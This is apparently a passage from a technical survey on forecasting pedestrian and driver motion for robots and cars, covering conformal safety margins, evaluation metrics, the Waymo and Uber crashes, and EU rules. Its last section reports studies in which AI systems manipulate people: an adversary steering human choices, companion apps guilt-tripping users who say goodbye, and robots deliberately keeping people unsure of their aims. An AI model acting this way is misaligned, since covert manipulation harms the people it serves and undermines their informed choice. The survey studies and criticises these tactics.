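Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, deal with the loop by running it in simulation before the robot moves:

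1. The robot forecasts everyone's movements and makes a plan with no margin.
2. A simulator shows how people would react if the robot followed that plan.
3. Conformal prediction compares the forecasts with the simulated reactions and sets a margin for each step ahead.
4. The robot makes a new plan with those margins and returns to step 2, until the plan and margins settle or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

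The planner also penalizes large changes from one round to the next, which helps the plan settle. Huang and colleagues found that the method could run in real time on an ordinary graphics card.

They tested it in 100 simulated runs with ten people, forecasting 1.25 s ahead. The target was at least 75% coverage, where coverage is the share of forecasts for which the person stayed inside the margins at all five steps.

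| Calibration | Coverage | Runs that reached the goal without a collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on people with no robot present | 85% | 99% | 11.4 s |
| Continually, from recent movements | 91% | 98% | 11.7 s |
| Interaction-aware, three rounds | 93% | 98% | 11.1 s |

The interaction-aware method had the best coverage and was slightly quicker, but it did not prevent more collisions. Even the method that ignored the robot exceeded its coverage target, so reactions in this simulation were too mild to show what happens when a guarantee fails badly.

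The formal guarantee is also weaker than the results suggest. It applies only if the loop settles, so that the final plan causes the same behaviour as the plan before it. Its limit on the chance of any failure is the sum of the failure rates permitted for each person at each step. With 5% for each of ten people at five steps, that sum is 250%, so there is no guarantee for the crowd as a whole. Guaranteeing that all ten people stay inside their margins 90% of the time would require a permitted failure rate of only 0.2% per person per step.

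A larger concern is that the same collision-avoidance program, ORCA, controlled the people in both the robot's simulator and the test. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why one round worked about as well as ten, and they expect that real people would require more rounds. But more rounds would not correct a simulator that models people's reactions incorrectly. In the Caltech dining hall, a robot whose planner assumed that people avoid collisions by a similar rule behaved erratically and did not respond when one person walked straight at it.

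### Allowing for the robot's next policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues learn from people's actual reactions, so they need no simulator. In each episode, the robot follows a fixed policy many times, records how people move, and measures the margin *q* that the policy needed. Before changing its policy, it adds an allowance for how much the change could alter people's behaviour. This uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, which keeps a guarantee valid even if an opponent shifts the data by a limited amount, but here the robot's own change of policy causes the shift.

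The size of the allowance depends on a gain, κ, which combines two sensitivities. Suppose that changing the margin by 1 m changes the robot's planned velocity by at most 0.4 m/s, and that a change of 1 m/s in the robot's velocity moves a person's trajectory by at most 0.5 m. The gain is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The new radius has to satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\,\lvert r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}\rvert$$

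The smallest radius that does so is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa} \;\;\text{if } q \le r_{\text{old}}, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q - \kappa r_{\text{old}}}{1-\kappa} \;\;\text{if } q > r_{\text{old}}$$

If the old radius is 2 m and the newly measured *q* is 1 m, the new radius is (1 + 0.2 × 2)/1.2, or 1.17 m. The extra 0.17 m covers the most that people's behaviour could change when the radius shrinks by 0.83 m. If the next measurement is also 1 m, the radius falls to 1.03 m.

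When people turn out to need more room, the radius has to grow beyond the new measurement, because widening it could change their behaviour again. With an old radius of 1 m, a new measurement of 1.2 m and a gain of 0.2, the new radius is 1.25 m. With a gain of 0.9 it would be 3 m, because each widening could change people's behaviour by almost as much. The formula no longer works at a gain of 1 or more, and the proof that the radius settles down requires a gain below one-third.

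The main test was a 5-second simulation of a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs in each episode and a target of 90%. The pedestrian moved away from the car, more strongly at close range, and the researchers deliberately used a predictor that did not account for this reaction.

| Rule | What happened to the radius | Share of pedestrians inside the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate and add the allowance | Shrank and settled near 0.78 m | Stayed at the 90% target |
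| Recalibrate without the allowance | Followed the latest measurement | Fell to near zero in early episodes, then recovered |
| Calibrate once, with no reaction to the car | Stayed near 0.54 m | Fell to near zero |

The early failure without the allowance probably happened the same way as in the hospital example, since the car began with a wide margin. These pedestrians left the tube largely because they were backing away from the car, which is the less dangerous direction, so near-zero coverage does not mean that the car hit nearly everyone. Still, the result shows that a tube labelled 90% can be almost useless after one change of policy.

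A second simulation, with a drone flying among five others, was less informative. The robust rule cut the radius from 8 m to about 1 m in five updates, and the drone made better progress. But no collisions occurred under any rule, even those without the allowance. The other drones had learned to fly among cautious neighbours and hardly reacted to the changes. The researchers also used a gain of 0.6, so their proof did not guarantee that the radius would settle.

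### Do real pedestrians meet the assumptions?

The method assumes that a small change in the robot's plan causes only a small change in what a person does. This is plausible for people passing a robot in a wide corridor, who may swerve a little more if it comes a little closer. The assumption fails when people make an either-or decision. Suppose a pedestrian crosses only if a car is at least 3 s away. She crosses if the car is 3.05 s away and waits if it is 2.95 s away. Five seconds later, that 0.1 s difference in the car's timing has changed her position by 7 m.

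The bound is hard to find even where it exists. A bound derived mathematically grows exponentially with the horizon. If each step can magnify a difference by 5%, fifty steps can magnify it more than elevenfold. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest instead estimating the sensitivity from trials with different margins, though this reduces confidence in the guarantee. Underestimating the sensitivity is dangerous. If the true gain in the worked example were 0.5 instead of 0.2, people's trajectories could shift by 0.42 m, well beyond the allowed 0.17 m.

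The robot's own plan can also change abruptly. In the 2.4 m corridor, a robot with a margin of 2 m cannot pass anyone, so it waits in a doorway. Updating the margin to 1.17 m lets it pass, although that update is based on data about people walking by a stationary robot. The simple formula does not cover this switch from waiting to passing, because it assumes that plans change gradually with the margin.

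A safe starting radius is easier to choose, at least in open spaces. The robot can begin with a margin wide enough to hold for any policy it might follow, although it will perform poorly at first. In a narrow building, a margin that wide may prevent the robot from moving at all.

The last requirement is repetition under the same conditions. A delivery robot that makes 20 comparable trips a day would need 50 days to collect 1,000 runs for one episode. Over those weeks, the mix of patients and visitors changes and the staff get used to the robot, so people's behaviour may shift even though the robot's policy has not. Fewer runs would shorten the wait but widen the margin.

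These papers report no tests of either conformal repair with real pedestrians. A developer can still use the repairs to choose more sensible margins, and should widen the margin before any change that brings the robot closer to people.

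## Testing a predictor and watching it in service

A developer can test a predictor in four steps. The developer first measures its accuracy on recordings, then checks it separately on people and vehicles that are rare in the data. Next, the predictor guides a robot in closed-loop trials. Once the robot is in service, software keeps comparing forecasts with what people do. The early steps take little enough effort to repeat after every software change, but the later ones can reveal faults that don't show up in recordings.

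### Accuracy at each horizon

The recordings should show people, and preferably places, that the predictor did not meet in training. In the standard 4.8 s test for pedestrians, which *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) also uses, the predictor first observes each person for 3.2 s. The two standard scores are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE):

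$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T\rVert$$

Here p̂_t is the forecast position at step *t*, p_t is the actual position and *T* is the number of steps. If a forecast is off by 0.2 m after one second, 0.5 m after two and 1.1 m after three, the ADE is 0.6 m and the FDE is 1.1 m.

If a robot brakes on a 2 s forecast and chooses routes on a 10 s forecast, its predictor needs these scores at both horizons, alongside the scores of a constant velocity model. Burns and colleagues also reported separate scores for steady walking, turning, speeding up and slowing down. Otherwise steady walking, the easiest case, would have dominated the average.

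A predictor's average error doesn't show how often it makes dangerous errors. Suppose one predictor is always wrong by 0.5 m, while another is wrong by 0.4 m in 98% of cases and by 5.4 m in the other 2%. Both have an average error of 0.5 m. If the robot adds a margin of 0.8 m and passes 200 people a day, the first predictor's error never exceeds the margin, while the second's exceeds it about four times a day.

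Real predictors also make some errors much larger than their average. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, the best network had an average final error of 0.49 m at 2.4 s, but 9.6% of its forecasts ended more than 1 m from the pedestrian. Averaging each forecast's error over the whole horizon hid most of these misses, since only 0.18% of forecasts had an average displacement error (ADE) above 1 m. The driving predictor in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) had an average error of 0.37 m overall and 7.38 m on the hardest 1% of cases.

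Developers can train a predictor specifically to reduce large errors. In the intersection study, giving 20% more weight to errors above 1 m reduced one network's ADE by 9.5% and the number of forecasts with an ADE above 1 m by 35%. All the data came from one intersection in Aachen, so the gain may not carry over elsewhere.

### How best-of-20 rewards scattered guesses

A best-of-*k* score, which counts only the closest of *k* guesses, can favour a predictor that knows very little.

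Suppose 100 people walk through a door at 1.4 m/s. Eighty go straight on, ten turn 45° to the left and ten turn 45° to the right. After 4.8 s, each is 6.7 m from the door. One predictor places all 20 of its guesses straight ahead. A second spaces its 20 guesses every 10° from 95° left to 95° right, regardless of where people are likely to go.

| Predictor | Average FDE, best of 20 | Average FDE of one guess picked at random | Guesses within 1 m of the person |
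|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 80% |
| Fan | 0.5 m | 5.7 m | 9% |

The fan has the lower best-of-20 error, although it is almost useless to a robot. A third predictor that sent 16 guesses straight on and two to each side would have an error of zero. A predictor that sent one guess straight on, ten to the left and nine to the right would also have an error of zero, because the score doesn't depend on how many guesses go each way. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) likewise notes that best-of-20 errors can fall without calibration improving.

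Negative log-likelihood shows the difference. If *p* is the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, the score is −ln *p*, and lower is better. The predictor that splits its guesses 16, 2 and 2 gives each outcome its true probability and scores 0.64 on average. The one that splits them 1, 10 and 9 scores 2.55. A predictor that gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite score, which may be too harsh for ranking predictors but is a useful warning to anyone planning to rely on one.

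Best-of-k can also reward clustered guesses, according to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026). When one outcome is much more likely than the rest, placing several guesses close together around it can reduce the smallest error by a few centimetres. Other scores, such as the miss rate, count only whether a guess lands inside a window around the true end point. A second guess in the same window adds nothing, so these scores reward spreading the guesses out.

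Some developers train a separate model for each score. Knoche and colleagues instead trained one model on likelihood and used its probabilities to pick the best six guesses for each score. This model achieved the best results on every score in Waymo's motion prediction benchmark, so training for good probabilities need not reduce accuracy. Some researchers already report both kinds of score. *AeroCast* (2026), which forecasts the paths of flying obstacles, reports likelihood and calibration error alongside ADE, FDE and best-of-five.

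### People and vehicles that are rare in the data

A developer can check whether a 90% prediction set also holds for children or wheelchair users by counting separately how often each group stays inside it. Each group needs enough data, because a small sample can hide a shortfall. With only ten recorded trips by wheelchair users, a set that really contains 70% of such trips has a 15% chance of containing at least nine of the ten, and so appearing to meet the 90% target.

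Most measured gaps are in detection, which comes before forecasting. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found that they missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations. The average difference in miss rate was about 20%. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023), the best method scored 32.1 out of 100 for detecting children, and the others scored 6 or less. The researchers suggest that a small child close to the camera looks much like a tall adult further away.

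Benchmarks can hide these gaps by how they group people. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) points out that the nuScenes benchmark puts children and adults in one pedestrian class, so the score mostly reflects adults.

Wheelchairs are also hard to detect. *Argoverse 2* (2023) reports poor results for wheelchairs, strollers and e-scooters despite plenty of training data. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) recorded people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park. The best of seven detectors scored 49.5 out of 100 at finding them and telling nine categories apart. The people recorded were graduate students acting as users of mobility aids, so results could be worse with real users.

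Much less is known about forecast errors for these groups. *Text to Blind Motion* (2024) reports no known earlier work on predicting how blind pedestrians move. There are reasons to expect differences. *VLM-VPI* (2026) cites evidence that children are less predictable and accept shorter gaps in traffic, while older adults walk more slowly and take longer to decide. It adds that current systems use the same safety margins for all ages.

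Until someone measures these errors, a developer should not assume that an overall figure applies to a children's ward. The developer should also test the predictor on the detector's output, not only on tracks cleaned up by hand. If the detector detects a child one second late, the predictor has one second less of movement to work from.

### Does accuracy on recordings lead to good driving?

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected several predictors to two planners and had each combination drive a simulated car through 50 difficult scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. The simple planner uses only the most probable forecast for each road user. The branching planner prepares separate plans for different forecasts and delays choosing between them. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a collision that is the car's fault makes the score for that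 scene 0.

| Predictor | FDE on recordings, best of six | Driving score, simple planner | Driving score, branching planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 1.07 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Autobot | 1.27 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR | 1.31 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 1.40 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple physics | 2.60–5.37 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Wayformer had the smallest prediction errors on recordings, but driving was best with MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR. With the simple planner, a simple physics model did as well as any neural network. The differences among the neural networks are uncertain because each scene counts for 2% of the result. With the branching planner, MTR's collision rate was 8% (four collisions) and MTR-Mini's was 2% (one collision).

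The choice of planner mattered more. Even with perfect forecasts, the simple planner caused collisions in 12% of scenes, compared with 2% for the branching planner. Stable forecasts also seemed to help the simple planner. Autobot's forecasts changed most from one moment to the next, which probably explains its poor score, since the planner had to keep changing course.

The predictors were also less accurate in these scenes than in ordinary traffic. Wayformer's FDE was 1.95 m in the simulations, compared with 1.23 m on the full set of recordings from the same source. A developer who tests only on ordinary traffic will underestimate the errors in the situations where a forecast matters most.

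*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for complete driving systems. Its displacement error measures how far a car's own planned path is from the path a human driver took, so it is weak evidence of how well a system forecasts other road users. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between this error and the closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. The system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score, though seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate link.

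A different open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight systems. This suggests that recordings are more informative when the score measures consequences instead of distance. But the closed-loop score also penalizes slow driving, which is partly why the system with the best safety results on recordings came fifth of eight. Anyone judging safety should therefore look at collisions separately.

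For driving systems based on vision-language models, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) found correlations between 0.42 and 0.66 from three groups of open-loop tests, with the weakest for tests of higher-level reasoning.

Tests on recordings can therefore be used to rule out bad predictors, but not to choose reliably among good ones, and they failed to detect the collapse of the household robots' assistance. Many simulations also leave out part of the problem. In Bouzidi and colleagues' scenes, the other road users repeated their recorded movements, so nobody could react to the car. A robot needs further trials with simulated people who respond to it, and then with real people at low speed.

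Real trials can rule out frequent collisions but not rare ones. After 300 encounters without a collision, a developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of encounters lead to one. A robot that passes 200 people a day could still have about two collisions daily.

### The pickup that two Waymo cars hit

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a pickup truck being towed backwards. The pickup was at an angle to the tow truck and stuck out into the car's lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the car's software version could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed this way. The car hit the pickup, and the tow truck drove on. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

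Waymo did not report why the prediction went wrong. The software may have relied too much on the direction the pickup was pointing. If a predictor projects a vehicle's motion in the direction it points, its forecast for a pickup towed at 10 m/s while pointing 20° away from its direction of travel will be nearly 7 m to one side of its true position after two seconds.

A larger set of ordinary recordings would probably not have caught the fault. If one in a million of a car's forecasts involves a vehicle towed like this, a test with 59,095 forecasts, as in the intersection study, has only a 6% chance of including one. The developer has to stage or simulate towed and other unusual vehicles and add them to the test.

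A developer can also test whether a predictor relies too heavily on the direction a vehicle faces, without having to think of specific cases such as tow trucks. The developer takes an ordinary recording and rotates a vehicle's body by 20°, leaving its positions unchanged. The forecast should still mostly follow the vehicle's actual movement. If the forecast turns with the body, the predictor may fail on anything that does not move in the direction it faces.

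Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's predictions and found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 s before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

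Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not tell that the woman was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification then stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that her goal was to travel along the lane, as is usual for a vehicle or bicycle there.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
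|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

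None of the forecasts before 1.5 s put her in the car's path. If the software had kept her earlier positions, even a constant-velocity model would probably have predicted that she would walk into that path.

The correct forecast came too late. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 m to stop, so it must start braking 2.1 s before impact. The software also delayed braking for one second after it detected the danger, as it was designed to do in emergencies.

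A test that changes only the label would have caught the prediction fault. A developer can take a recording of someone crossing a road, switch the label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" halfway across, and check that the forecast barely changes. Accuracy tests on hand-labelled recordings would probably have missed the fault, because each person in them keeps the same label throughout. Testing the predictor on people crossing away from crosswalks would also have been useful. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design did not allow for them.

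After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when its label changed. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. That version classified the woman correctly 4.5 s before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 s before it. The newer version also included other changes, so the result does not show how much keeping past positions contributed.

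### Noticing in service that forecasts are failing

A robot needs 5 s to check a 5 s forecast in full, but after half a second it can compare the first part with the person's actual position. If the person has left the prediction set, the robot can widen its forecast by lowering its confidence in the model. If the next check fails too, it can ignore the forecast for that person, allow for everywhere they could reach, and slow down or stop if necessary.

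Some signs of trouble appear before a forecast fails. In Tempe, the car's label for the pedestrian switched several times between 3.8 and 2.7 s before impact. If the switching had triggered braking, the car could have started to brake 2.7 s before impact and stopped in time within its own limits.

The drawback of such a rule is false alarms. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that mistaken detections would cause extreme manoeuvres. It later removed the delay and told the NTSB that hard braking for false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

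A slower check can detect gradual changes, such as a new ward layout or staff who have stopped stepping aside. Suppose the robot uses 90% prediction sets and counts how many of the last 50 people moved outside theirs. If the sets are still accurate, the expected count is five. If misses are also independent, the chance of 11 or more is less than 1%, so the robot could raise an alarm at 11. This would catch a rise in the true miss rate from 10% to 30% about 92% of the time, but a rise to 15% only 12% of the time. To detect smaller changes reliably, the robot must count more people. The developer should also keep separate counts for different places and groups, because a problem on the children's ward may not show up in the total.

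Robots in a fleet can also warn each other. If the first Waymo car had reported its failed forecast and the pickup's position, nearby cars could have kept well clear until someone investigated.

None of these checks helps with a person the sensors have not detected, or with someone whose first unexpected step brings them within the robot's reach. The separate stopping check must work even when the forecast and its monitor both fail.

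### Crash rates and the EU Machinery Regulation

Waymo publishes crash rates that compare its fleet with human drivers. These rates are good evidence about the whole system, including its sensors, planner, brakes and choice of roads, but weak evidence about the predictor, because a cautious planner can compensate for bad forecasts. A poor planner can also crash with perfect forecasts, as the simple planner did in 12% of Bouzidi and colleagues' scenes. An injury-crash rate would also omit the two collisions with the pickup, because nobody was hurt, even though all 444 cars had the fault. To judge the predictor, an outsider would need its forecasts and a record of what happened afterwards, including the many cases in which a bad forecast did no harm.

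From January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will make some record-keeping compulsory for machines that keep learning in use. It does not cover ordinary road cars, which have their own approval rules. Besides requiring an outside body to assess self-learning safety components, it makes several demands of the manufacturer:

- The risk assessment has to cover hazards from the ways in which the machine is meant to change after it is sold.
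- The machine must not act outside its defined task and space for movement.
- The machine has to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year so that authorities can check compliance.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

If a robot retrains its predictor every night as part of a safety function, the manufacturer would have to show that any version it might learn stays within these limits. The regulation does not set a maximum forecast error or a minimum coverage for prediction sets, so the manufacturer has to choose those figures and justify them to the assessor.

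## When forecasting a person becomes manipulation

Suppose a companion robot has three possible replies when a resident says good night. For each one, it forecasts the chance that she will stay and talk for another ten minutes:

| Reply | Chance that she stays | Expected extra talk |
|---|---|---|
| A plain good night | 5% | 0.5 min |
| A hint that she is leaving too soon | 30% | 3 min |
| A promise of some news if she waits | 40% | 4 min |

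If the robot's reward is minutes of conversation, it will promise her some news. In general, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_y P(y \mid a)\,R(y)$$

where *a* is an action, *y* is a possible response, *P(y | a)* is the forecast and *R* is the robot's reward. A car that merges ahead of a driver because it predicts that she will brake does much the same calculation. Nobody has to program the robot to exploit her curiosity. It only needs a reward that depends on what she does, and forecasts good enough to tell the three replies apart.

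### A program that learned to steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this mechanism on people. They trained a small neural network on records of people playing a simple game, until it could predict their next choice. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against this network until it could push the network's choices towards a target. Finally, the adversary played against new human participants.

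In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. Judging from simulations, the adversary probably rewarded the target square early on. Once people had settled on that square, it assigned the other square's rewards to moments when they were unlikely to choose it, so they rarely saw those rewards.

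In the second game, people pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary changed only the timing of the rare symbols, which raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 rounds. It had no information about the person playing and used only what it had learned from a model of other people.

The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the participant could give the adversary some money, which the experimenters tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. Another version, trained by the same method but rewarded for making the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them.

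The games show that a more accurate model of people gives an adversary more control. In simulations of the first game, an adversary trained on a model of human players got that model to choose the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm. The games were short and had low stakes, so they do not show that a machine could steer someone's important decisions.

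### Where influence becomes manipulation

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) calls a robot's policy influential if it earns the robot more reward than its original policy and people behave differently in response. This definition includes a delivery robot that keeps moving slowly down a corridor so that visitors make room, which few people would call manipulation.

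Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four features that help to tell the two apart:

- Incentive: changing the person's behaviour or state of mind would raise the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system acts on that incentive systematically, as if planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. This does not imply that the system has a mind, and its designers remain responsible.
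- Covertness: the person does not know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than if the system had not acted.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine these into a single definition, but they think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but do not agree. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that a guilt trip can work even on someone who recognizes it.

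What counts as harm is also disputed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmful outcomes from harmful processes in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They hold that bypassing someone's ability to reason wrongs that person even if the outcome does them no damage.

A self-driving car may nudge into a lane so that the driver behind will brake. The car has the incentive and the intent to influence her, but this is not manipulation in any ordinary sense, because she can see what it is doing and loses only about a second. It may still be coercion if she brakes only because the alternative is a crash. The car can avoid coercing her by moving over early and slowly enough for her to refuse to let it in.

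A therapy robot that urges a patient to exercise is harder to judge. Suppose she asked for it after a hip operation because she knows she tends to skip exercises. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot can influence someone ethically if it is open about doing so, works towards what that person wants, and lets them refuse once they understand what it is doing. The robot shares this patient's goal, so the judgement depends on how it pursues that goal. The review *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026) describes robots that moved closer to people, held eye contact, told them that others were doing the same thing, or contacted a caregiver about missed medicine. In nine of the studies (24%), the robot adapted its persuasion to the individual.

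If the robot reminds the patient that exercise will help her climb stairs again, it gives her a reason she can weigh. If it sounds disappointed every morning because it has learned that she gives in whenever it does, it is manipulating her, even though exercise is good for her. It may also push her to exercise on a day when she is in pain and should rest, because forecasting whether she will comply doesn't establish whether she should.

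The companion robot that promises a resident news to keep her from going to bed is the clearest case of manipulation. Its incentive conflicts with what she just said she wants to do, and the promise works best if she does not know why the robot made it.

Companion apps already use such tactics. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user and say goodbye 1,200 times on six popular apps. The apps answered 37% of the farewells with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. One app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none, so a companion app can work without them.

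In experiments with 3,300 US adults, an app's manipulative replies to users' goodbyes increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, which is good evidence that the tactics worked against users' interests. The replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

The apps in this study reacted when users said goodbye. A home robot that has learned its owner goes to bed at ten could start a story at 9:55, before she says goodnight. She would have less reason to suspect that it was trying to keep her up.

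### A car that drivers learned to resist

People can learn to resist influence if the robot keeps using the same tactic. In the first experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, people shared a simulated road with a car designed to slow them down. The car's reward fell as the person drove faster, and fell further if the two cars collided. The car planned with the leader–follower model and treated each encounter as new.

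Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Both groups earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions, so the car's goal conflicted with theirs.

The car slowed people down at first, but its influence faded. By the end, online participants passed it more often on the highway and at the intersection. Their behaviour did not change significantly at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. In all three settings, the ten drivers got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first. They had practised without the car until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving skills probably explain little of the change.

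### How a drone and a car kept their influence

An earlier paper, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, proposed that a robot could keep its influence by making people unsure of its aims. The researchers added a term to the robot's reward:

$$R = \sum_t r_t + \lambda H(b)$$

Here r_t is the ordinary reward at time *t*, *b* is the person's belief about what the robot is trying to do, and *H* is entropy, which is highest when the person is most uncertain. The number λ sets how much the robot gains from this uncertainty.

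In a test of the idea, 11 participants carried blocks across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. If the person insisted on going first, the drone backed up. The ordinary version of the drone always gave way at the same distance. The other version switched at random between giving way early and letting people come closer first, so that they could not tell how much weight it gave to avoiding a collision.

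Each participant met each drone 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up, and the researchers concluded that it kept its influence throughout. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the ordinary drone, but the increase in its backing-up time was not statistically significant. Backing-up time is an imperfect measure of influence because it depends partly on when the drone is programmed to give way.

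The 2025 paper takes a more general approach, in which the robot models how people adapt to it. In simplified form, the model is

$$a_H = \pi_H(s, z), \qquad z' = g_s(z, \phi, \dots), \qquad \phi' = g_l(\phi, \dots)$$

The person's action a_H depends on the situation *s* and on their current strategy *z*, such as driving cautiously. The function g_s describes how the strategy changes from one moment to the next, and φ describes the person's way of changing it, which can itself shift over time. The dots stand for the situation and what both parties have just done. Suppose a driver brakes the first five times a car cuts in, then starts to speed up to block it. A car with a fixed model still predicts that she will brake. A car with the new model can detect that its own merging changed her behaviour, and can account for such changes when it plans.

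Twenty people drove alongside this car and two others in a simulator, meeting each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. Of the two other cars, one used the original leader–follower planner, and the second used the same planner with random noise added to its actions.

| Measure | Result for the car that modelled adaptation |
|---|---|
| Participants' progress | Lower than with either of the other cars, in both settings |
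| Collisions at the intersection | Fewer than with either of the other cars |
| Collisions on the highway | About as many as with the noisy car |
| How predictable participants found it | Less predictable than either of the other cars |
| How much participants felt they changed their driving | More than with either of the other cars |

This car still slowed people down at the end of the experiment. Random noise was not enough to keep slowing them down, so erratic behavior does not by itself preserve influence. Participants knew they were changing their driving, so the influence was not fully covert, but they found it hard to anticipate the car and therefore to work around it.

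The lower number of collisions at the intersection is encouraging but weak evidence about real roads, because people lost only points when they crashed in the simulator. "Long-term" here also means dozens of encounters rather than months of living with a robot. The researchers suggest that the intersection was safer because people had clearer expectations about who would go first.

### The conflict with transparency

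Legible motion is meant to help people work out a robot's goal early, but the drone's extra reward encourages it to keep them uncertain. If someone is 90% sure that the drone will give way, the entropy of that belief is 0.47 bits. At 50% it is 1 bit, the maximum, so the drone gets the most extra reward when people have no idea whether it will give way. In the 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues write that designers usually make robots reveal their intentions, but that they propose robots that may mislead people.

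This is a bad trade-off for a robot that could hurt someone, because a person who does not know whether it will stop cannot judge when it is safe to walk past. The method also counts as covert by Carroll and colleagues' test, since it works by keeping people from understanding the robot's aims.

Sagheb and colleagues make a reasonable case for managing robots' influence on people, because robots affect people whether or not anyone plans for it. If self-driving cars always yield, human drivers may learn to cut in front of them. If the cars repeatedly merge in front of human drivers, those drivers may also become more aggressive. A designer who ignores these effects may not notice them until many drivers have changed their habits.

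This is a good argument for modelling how people adapt, but not for hiding a robot's goal. A developer could use the same model to check that a new car will not make the drivers around it more aggressive. In the experiments, the car's reward rose as people drove more slowly, even if they were already driving at a safe speed.

A robot could also keep its right of way openly. If people always push ahead of a hospital robot, it could announce that it will go first at every second crossing, and then do so whenever that is safe. People would know what to expect, and the robot would still get through. Sagheb and colleagues did not test a robot like this.

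### Newer evidence from chatbots and social robots

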